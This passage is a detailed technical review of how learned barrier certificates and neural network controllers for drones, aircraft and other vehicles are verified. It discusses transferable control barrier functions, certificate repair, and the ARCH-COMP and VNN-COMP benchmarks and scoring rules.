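The third condition applies wherever the vehicle might be, so the check has to cover far more states than the starting set. Wu and colleagues' verifier follows a limited starting set over many steps, while a verifier checking a certificate has to follow only one step, but from the whole state space.

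Each condition becomes a search for a counterexample:

- a starting state with B(x) > 0
- a crash state with B(x) ≤ 0
- a state outside the crash set with B(x′) > λ·B(x)

The third search involves the policy, the motion and two copies of B. If the motion is also modelled by a network, one can join all of these into a single network and give it to a standard verifier. Each task in the annual competition for such verifiers consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition's cersyve benchmark contains tasks of this kind for learned certificates. The trained function becomes a proof only once a sound verifier has shown that no counterexample exists.

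### One barrier for many maps

Wu and colleagues train their drones for one arrangement of obstacles, and most learned certificates are also limited to one arrangement. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train a barrier that a drone can use on a new map without retraining.

Their barrier reverses the sign of the one above, so a function h is at least zero in safe states and negative inside an obstacle. It is also a control barrier function, which doesn't certify a fixed policy but requires only that some permitted action keeps h from falling too fast near the boundary of the safe region. Formally, h must change at a rate of at least −γh under the best action, where γ is a positive constant. In flight, an ordinary controller proposes an action, and a small optimisation finds the closest action that satisfies this inequality for every obstacle.

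The network describes the drone's situation relative to a single spherical obstacle, so on a map with four spheres, the drone evaluates it four times, once for each sphere. Verifying the network once could then cover all maps, but only if the relative description contains enough information to predict its own next value.

Omitting the obstacle's direction from a barrier's inputs can make collisions more likely. Bhave and Khound's simplest flying example is an aircraft in a vertical plane whose engine pushes along its body axis. If it climbs towards an obstacle, it can slow down only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it. If it descends towards one, it can brake with its engine, which is more effective than gravity. A barrier without the direction treats the two cases as the same. The team trained one barrier with the direction and one without it, then started the aircraft at speed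 from below the obstacle. In the 65 starts where braking could prevent a crash, the barrier without the direction allowed 16 collisions and the barrier with it allowed 5. When the aircraft started from above, the two performed about equally well.

Counting variables can reveal such omissions before training. A quadrotor has 12 state variables and a sphere has 4, three for its centre and one for its radius. Moving the whole scene in any of three directions, or rotating it about the vertical, does not change the encounter, so 12 + 4 − 4 = 12 independent numbers should describe it. The team's first description had only nine. Their second has 16 numbers measured from the drone's point of view, 12 of them independent. The team proves that this description determines its own rate of change exactly.

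A description that omits a variable is still safe to use if we assume the worst value for it. If the aircraft's description omits its direction, this would mean assuming the weaker braking everywhere.

### What the transfer theorem needs

Bhave and Khound prove that if the barrier satisfies its conditions on a region of relative states, it satisfies them for every sphere on every map. The drone then stays out of all the spheres while it remains in that region, provided that one action can satisfy every obstacle's constraint at once. The theorem assumes continuous time, but the real controller holds each action for 0.05 seconds.

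The theorem requires the conditions to hold throughout the region, but the team checked only random samples, so it has not shown this for any of its three trained networks. For the two simpler vehicles, the samples were small boxes, and the verifier proved the condition for every state in most of the boxes. For the quadrotor, the samples were individual states. The table gives the results near the boundary of the safe region.

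| Vehicle | Sampled | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Point with limited acceleration | boxes | 99.36% |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane | boxes | 96.85% |
| Quadrotor | states | 99.98% |
| Quadrotor, body not rotating | states | 99.06% |

A box that fails the check may be a false alarm. The quadrotor was checked at single states, where the check is exact, so each failure is a real violation of the barrier condition. Bhave and Khound describe the result as a statistical estimate, not a proof over the whole domain. With the nine-number description, only 69.6% of the states without rotation passed.

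### Testing on maps that the developers had not used

The simulated flights took place on 48 maps, each with one to four spheres. The team used 24 of the maps while developing the controller, so good results on those could partly reflect tuning. They set the other 24 aside until the end. On each map, the quadrotor started from rest at each of 12 points.

The drone never collided on either set of maps, but it had a safeguard in addition to the barrier. Before each action, the controller simulates the next step, followed in one version by 1.3 seconds of braking. If the barrier would become negative, the controller looks for a more cautious action, and if none passes, it brakes. This safeguard intervened in 2 to 13% of steps, and Bhave and Khound have no proof for it.

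| Quadrotor controller | Maps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier and safeguard | all 48 | 0 of 576 runs, with either version |
| Barrier alone | all 48 | 5 of 576 |
| Safeguard alone, one step ahead | 24 held back | 23 of 288 |
| Safeguard alone, with braking | 24 held back | 10 of 288 |

The barrier and the safeguard are therefore both necessary. The margin around the obstacles also mattered. The barrier should keep the drone at least 40 cm from every sphere, but one to seven flights in each set of runs came up to 25 cm closer than that.

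There were no collisions in 288 runs on the held-out maps, which suggests a collision rate below about 1% on similar maps. In another 288 runs among six to ten obstacles with narrow gaps, the drone collided once when using the one-step safeguard and never when using the longer one. All the obstacles were stationary spheres. The team trained each barrier only once, so it is unknown how much another training run would change the results.

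With the longer safeguard, a conventional barrier, written by hand from the distance to the obstacle, was as safe as the learned one for drones starting from rest, and drones using it reached the goal more often. The learned barrier better identified which fast approaches it could handle. It classed 48 of 288 fast starts as safe, and none of those ended in a collision. The hand-written barrier classed only 27 as safe at the setting that also avoided collisions. At more permissive settings it classed more as safe, but some of those ended in collisions.

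Most of the remaining fast starts ended in a crash, always from states in which braking alone could not save the drone. At least some of these were not inevitable collision states, because the most permissive hand-written barriers led to only 133 to 164 collisions from the same starts, compared with 182 or 183 for the learned one. Swerving must have saved some of the drones that could not stop.

### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

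Lv and colleagues start from a policy that already has a certificate and ask what to do when a new obstacle appears. Their example is a robot that repeatedly inspects the same mine. The old policy may drive into the obstacle, and the old certificate may be negative there. Retraining both from scratch is slow, and a shield has to intervene each time the robot passes the obstacle.

They instead draw a box around the obstacle and leave the policy and certificate outside it unchanged. Inside the box, they look for a new certificate and, if necessary, a new policy. The new certificate must be at or below zero wherever the robot can enter the box and positive on the obstacle, and it must satisfy the third condition in between. The two certificates must also be compatible at the edge of the box. In particular, a robot that leaves the box must arrive where the old certificate is at or below zero,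 so that the old proof applies from there. The program uses reachability analysis to find where the robot can enter and leave.

The repair procedure first changes only the last layer of the certificate network. This layer outputs a weighted sum, so with the rest of the network and the policy fixed, each condition at a given state is a linear inequality in the layer's weights. A standard linear programming solver can solve thousands of these inequalities quickly. If there is no solution, the procedure adjusts the policy as well. If that also fails, it trains a new policy and certificate for the box alone.

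The program imposes the inequalities only at the points of a grid, but with a margin that makes them valid in between. If B can change by at most 1 per metre and every state is within 1 cm of a grid point, then B ≤ −0.01 at the grid points guarantees B ≤ 0 everywhere. Bhave and Khound's sampling lacks this step. The grid method takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, as splitting into boxes does.

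Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems, none of which involves a drone. The new obstacles were randomly placed regions of forbidden states. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | Retraining everything, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
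| Mountain Car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

Retraining everything failed within its two-hour limit whenever a second or third obstacle was added. The paper reports that repair is 17.3 times as fast on average, but this average covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, where the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 26. The first repair took more than five minutes on Mountain Car and more than 15 on the pendulum, because the program had to train a new policy for the box. Later repairs were faster because each started from the previous repair's certificate.

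The size of the box also matters. On Mountain Car and the pendulum, changing the last layer was enough at the default size. With a box 40% smaller, the program found no solution in time, and a box 40% larger required new training. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

When the final check succeeds, the theorem guarantees, within the model, that the policy will always avoid both the old and new obstacles. It doesn't cover the loss in performance, which the team measured in simulation. After five new obstacles, the average reward over 1,000 runs was 16.2% below the original policy's. The team also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs. On B1 with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times, took 573 seconds of computing in total and succeeded in 97% of runs. Repair took 96 seconds, including the time to find the certificates, and succeeded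 in every run.

The theorem applies to runs that begin in the starting set with the repaired policy. A robot already mid-run when the obstacle appears has no such guarantee, so it needs another way to stay safe while the program computes the repair.

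## ARCH-COMP and VNN-COMP: the shared test suites

Most of the teams in the earlier sections chose their own vehicle, network and starting set, which makes their results hard to compare. Two annual competitions give every tool the same tasks. ARCH-COMP's category for neural-network controllers tests tools on closed loops. Each task consists of equations of motion, a trained network, a starting set and a requirement, and a tool tries to prove that every run meets the requirement or to find one that doesn't. VNN-COMP mostly tests tools on single networks with no vehicle attached, including the ACAS Xu networks.

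In the latest round of ARCH-COMP, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The organisers do not rank the tools. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Only three benchmarks (cruise control, robot navigation and VerticalCAS) are about keeping clear of another object. In most of the others, a controller has to balance a pendulum, steady a vehicle or reach a target.

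### How much the starting sets cover

The table gives three of the tasks exactly. Sasaki and colleagues don't state the range of conditions in which each vehicle normally operates, so the last column is a rough estimate based on assumed ranges.

| | Starting set | Unsafe set | Horizon | Share of plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | car ahead at 90 to 110 m, doing 32 to 32.2 m/s; own car at 10 to 11 m, doing 30 to 30.2 m/s; neither accelerating | gap below 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel at the car's own speed | 5 s | about 3 in a million |
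| Spacecraft docking | each position coordinate 70 to 106 m from the other craft; each velocity coordinate −0.28 to 0.28 m/s | speed above 0.2 m/s plus 0.002054 m/s for every metre of distance | 40 s | about 1% |
| Robot navigation | x and y from 2.9 to 3.1; heading and speed zero | x and y both between 1 and 2 | 6 s | about 1 in 600 positions, at a single heading and speed |

For cruise control, the estimate assumes gaps up to 200 m and speeds up to 40 m/s, and ignores acceleration. For docking, it includes every state that is no more than 150 m from the other craft and within the speed limit. For navigation, it assumes a square floor five units wide, excluding the obstacle.

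In the cruise-control task, the car ahead suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². All four tools proved the task safe, the slowest in 3.2 seconds. But the proof is little evidence that the network brakes well, because a car that never braked would pass too. From the closest start, a car that held 30.2 m/s would still have a gap of about 67 m after five seconds, more than the required 52 m. It would hit the car ahead about five seconds after the end of the test. The starting set has not changed since at least 2022, when *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) listed the same numbers.

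No tool has solved the docking task, which tests whether a spacecraft obeys a speed limit, not whether it avoids a collision. The spacecraft could not hit the other one during the 40-second test, because even at the highest permitted speed it would need more than five minutes to reach it from the nearest corner of the starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved formula for the speed limit, which no other benchmark has. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At its nearest corner, the fastest spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-approximation of only 0.007 m/s can cause a false alarm. If the spacecraft coasted inwards from there, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds. JuliaReach did find a proof for a smaller starting set, in which its developers halved the range of each velocity coordinate and so raised the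 smallest margin to about 0.2 m/s.

The navigation task is the closest to ordinary collision avoidance, because the obstacle lies on the straight line between the start and the goal. The robot must steer around it and be in the goal region after six seconds. The suite includes two networks for this task, one trained the standard way on single states and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA proved the standard network safe in 412 seconds and the set-trained network safe in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the set-trained one. The remaining two tools proved only the set-trained network safe. As with Wu and colleagues' drones, training for verification made the proof much easier.

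The size of the starting set also matters for the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 state variables and no obstacle. The quadrotor starts with each coordinate of its position and velocity between −0.4 and 0.4 and must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers shrank each of the six ranges by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

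Starting sets this small are common in the suite. In the competition's results, CORA's proof for a cart that balances a pole has an asterisk because the team reduced each of the starting set's four ranges to 40% of its width. The proof therefore covers 2.6% of the original set.

### VerticalCAS, without a mid-air collision

The suite includes a reduced form of VerticalCAS. It has nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons, slightly smaller than those that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe. The intruder flies level, initially 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending at one of four speeds. The previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and 25 seconds remain until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The ownship must stay more than 100 ft from the intruder's altitude for ten seconds.

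At the end of those ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so being within 100 ft vertically is not yet a near mid-air collision. A system could fail this test and still keep the aircraft safely apart.

The full requirement applies to every acceleration that the pilot might choose. Because this creates too many branches for some tools, the organisers also allow two simpler versions. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and in the other, the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions and agreed on every result.

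| Rate of descent at the start | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Could the ownship stay clear by accelerating upwards at g/3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved | yes |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated | yes |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated | not from every starting altitude |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated | no |

The last column follows from the equations of motion. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is g/3. At 25.5 ft/s, an ownship that starts 129 ft above the intruder and uses this acceleration from the first second still comes within 99.5 ft after two seconds. At 28.5 ft/s, every start leads to a violation. No policy could pass at these two speeds, so the failures there aren't evidence against the networks. They resemble crashes from inevitable collision states.

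### Drawing tasks from traffic

A benchmark can also cover more situations by adding many tasks instead of enlarging the starting sets. CommonRoad is a collection of traffic scenarios for testing software that plans a car's path. One proposal uses it to generate thousands of verification tasks in which a car has to avoid collisions. Tools would then be tested on many road layouts and arrangements of other vehicles, whereas ARCH-COMP's cruise-control task has one lane and one car ahead that always brakes in the same way.

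The controller in the CommonRoad proposal is not learned, however, so the tasks would test how well a tool handles the car's motion and the surrounding traffic, but not whether it can analyse a neural network. Replacing the controller with a network would require training that covers all those situations and inputs that describe a varying number of vehicles. The highway study by Prebet and colleagues suggests this would be difficult, since both of its trained networks failed even though its model has only one lane.

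### How CLIPPER joins the motion to the network

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested their algorithm, CLIPPER, on tasks from the 2025 suite, which the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes. The 2026 suite has the same 12 benchmarks.

Verifiers for single networks are fast because they enclose each neuron's output between two linear functions, then combine these functions layer by layer on a graphics processor. A vehicle's equations of motion contain terms that do not fit this scheme directly, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER converts these terms into a form that fits.

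It begins with a grid over the range of states and an upper and a lower value at each grid point. When these values are joined up, the true function lies between the two resulting surfaces. The algorithm then replaces each surface with a single linear function. For the upper one, it picks a slope a and adds the smallest constant b that keeps the function above every grid value U(p):

b = max over grid points p of (U(p) − a·p)

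The result is a valid bound for any slope, so the program can adjust the slope freely to make the bound tighter.

Air drag, for example, depends on the square of the speed v. If v lies between 0 and 2 and the grid points are 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 0, 1 and 4. With a slope of 2, b is 0, so the bound is 2v, which is too high by 1 at v = 1. If the program splits the range at v = 1, it can use v on the lower half and 3v − 2 on the upper half. The largest error then falls from 1 to 1/4.

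Once the motion also has linear bounds, the program can chain the network and the motion over the whole run and treat them as one large network. It can then bound a later state directly in terms of the starting state, which preserves relations between variables. By default, it uses a faster method that bounds the states with a box after every step, and it uses the chained bounds only where the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement.

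If even those bounds are too loose, the program splits a range of states or a neuron's on/off status, choosing the split it estimates will improve the final bound most. It can split the states at any step. On Akinwande and colleagues' two test problems, allowing splits at later steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

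CLIPPER never split a neuron in the ARCH-COMP tasks. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, but only seven could be either on or off within the sets of states CLIPPER analyzed. Most of the error came from the motion, so these tasks hardly test whether a tool can handle a large network. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also tried the braking car that takes GAN-generated images as input. CLIPPER proved that 1,116 of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues' method had left unresolved were safe.

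### Ten of twelve, in discrete time

The study covers nine of the benchmarks, or 12 instances, since some benchmarks have several networks. It leaves out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and the cart with a pole. CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 instances, including every one that any other tool solved. To solve one of the eight instances whose specifications seem to be true, a tool has to produce a proof. For the other four, whose specifications seem to be false, it only has to finish computing its sets of reachable states.

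| Tool | Solved, discrete time | Proofs among the eight that seem true | Settled in the 2026 competition, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | – |
| CORA | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | – |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | – |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 11 |

CLIPPER proved one more instance than CORA, a task that involves controlling the rotation of a rigid body. CLIPPER was also much faster on cruise control, taking 0.5 seconds compared with CORA's 60.4. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation networks, and it computed the smallest final set in six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify support only four of the instances, mainly because they require networks of rectified linear units.

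The last column counts results for the same 12 instances in their original form, where the vehicle moves continuously and the network updates its command at fixed intervals. Akinwande and colleagues instead calculate the vehicle's state at each step by taking its previous state and adding the rate of change there multiplied by the length of the step. The organisers recommend this method, called forward Euler integration, for discrete-time versions, but it produces a different system. A proof about that system may not hold for the original vehicle, either at the steps or between them.

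In the continuous-time version, CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled every instance except docking, but in the discrete-time study, neither could settle the quadrotor, and CROWN-Reach solved only four instances. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code. They checked their settings against those from the competition, but their comparison still shows how well CROWN-Reach works on a type of problem it wasn't built for more than how well it works on continuous-time problems.

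No tool in the study solved the quadrotor or the docking task in discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues count both among the eight true specifications, but their evidence is only that random runs did not violate them. The continuous-time proofs make it plausible that the quadrotor specification is true, but there is no proof for docking in either continuous or discrete time.

Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools' verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, so changes in the tools are unlikely to distort a comparison between the two years. The main change is in speed. JuliaReach's time for one double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

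### Four specifications that appear to be false

Akinwande and colleagues simulated runs from random starting states to look for violations, using the same samples for every tool. They found violations in four instances. Three of these four specifications are true in the original, continuous version.

| Specification | Violation in discrete time | Result in continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid network: reach a target region | a run that is outside the region at every step | proved by all four tools |
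| TORA, tanh network: reach the same region | a run that is outside the region at every step | proved by all four tools |
| Single pendulum: keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 s | a run that enters the forbidden range | proved by three tools |
| Airplane: limit sideways position and three angles for 2 s | a run that exceeds a limit | violated, as three tools confirmed |

In TORA, a cart on a spring carries a rotating weight that the network controls. The specification requires every run to enter a target region at some step. TORA has no random disturbance, so a single run that never enters the region is a counterexample, apart from rounding errors. Akinwande and colleagues understate this when they write that such a run only "suggests" that the specification fails.

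No controller could bring the cart into the target region in the discrete version, however, so the networks are not at fault. On a frictionless surface, a cart on a spring keeps swinging equally far, but with Euler steps of half a second, the swing grows by about 12% per step and is three times as large after ten steps. The rotating weight can change the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1, which is far too little to compensate.

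The pendulum's result depends on small differences in timing. It starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and must get below 1 within half a second. An Euler step moves the pendulum at the speed it had when the step began, so it lags slightly behind a real pendulum that is speeding up towards the target. In the 2026 competition, immrax modelled the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, which had the same effect, and it found a run that misses the deadline. The other three tools kept the 0.05-second intervals and proved the specification.

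Only the airplane's specification is false in both versions. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation and confirmed it with a set-based calculation, which accounts for the errors an ordinary simulation makes. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable, and the airplane moved more than one unit sideways within 0.7 seconds. It starts out moving sideways at about 1.27 units per second, so the network has less than 0.8 seconds to slow it down.

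A false specification is still useful in a competition because it tests whether a tool can find a counterexample and whether an unsound tool will report a proof. In their discrete-time study, Akinwande and colleagues did not test whether the tools could find counterexamples. They turned off CROWN-Reach's counterexample search and avoided CORA's to measure how long the reachable sets took to compute.

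### How VNN-COMP scores an answer

VNN-COMP does rank its tools, and its rules influence what the tools claim. For each property of a network, a tool has a limited time to answer "holds" or "violated". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the scores:

- a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points,
- a wrong answer costs 150 points,
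- no answer, a crash of the program or a timeout earns nothing.

One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, so answering raises a tool's expected score only when the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right. In a benchmark with ten tasks, a tool with nine correct answers and one wrong one scores −60 points, while a tool that gives one correct answer and leaves the rest unanswered scores 10. Speed earns no bonus, so there is no reason to risk a mistake by finishing early.

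The penalty discourages guesses but does not guarantee that accepted proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool answers "holds" and another "violated", the second has to supply an input that violates the condition. If no tool finds such an input, a false "holds" earns 10 points, the same as a real proof. The risk is highest for properties with rare violations, which are also the ones for which a developer most needs a proof.

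For 2026, the organisers changed how they check these inputs. Computers round their results, so two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. Earlier rounds allowed for this by accepting inputs that violated the condition only within a small tolerance. This loosened the property, so an input that violated only the looser version could contradict a tool that had proved the original.

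Suppose a network's output must stay below zero, and its true maximum is −0.00005. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces this maximum would count as a violation. Under the new rules, the input itself must lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. There are then three possible results:

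| Output computed by the organisers | Points for answering "violated" | Does it refute a tool that answered "holds"? |
|---|---|---|
| violates the condition exactly | 10 | yes |
| violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| does not violate it even within the tolerance | −150 | no |

The new rule protects correct proofs, but it still gives full points to both the tool that reports −0.00005 as a violation and the tool that proves the property, even though their answers contradict each other. A developer who wants to know whether a network is safe therefore has to look at the individual answers as well as the total score.

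The organisers' program also rounds numbers, so an input very close to the boundary may count as a violation on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing which software is used makes the verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation.

Until recently, VNN-COMP's file format could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. The 2026 version can, and it also allows nonlinear operations, so someone could write a few steps of a closed loop as a single task. The cersyve tasks for learned barrier certificates already include one step of motion. ARCH-COMP has no comparable format. Its organisers distribute the specifications as plain text, and the VerticalCAS description gives climb rates of 1,500 feet per second, which must be a mistake for feet per minute.
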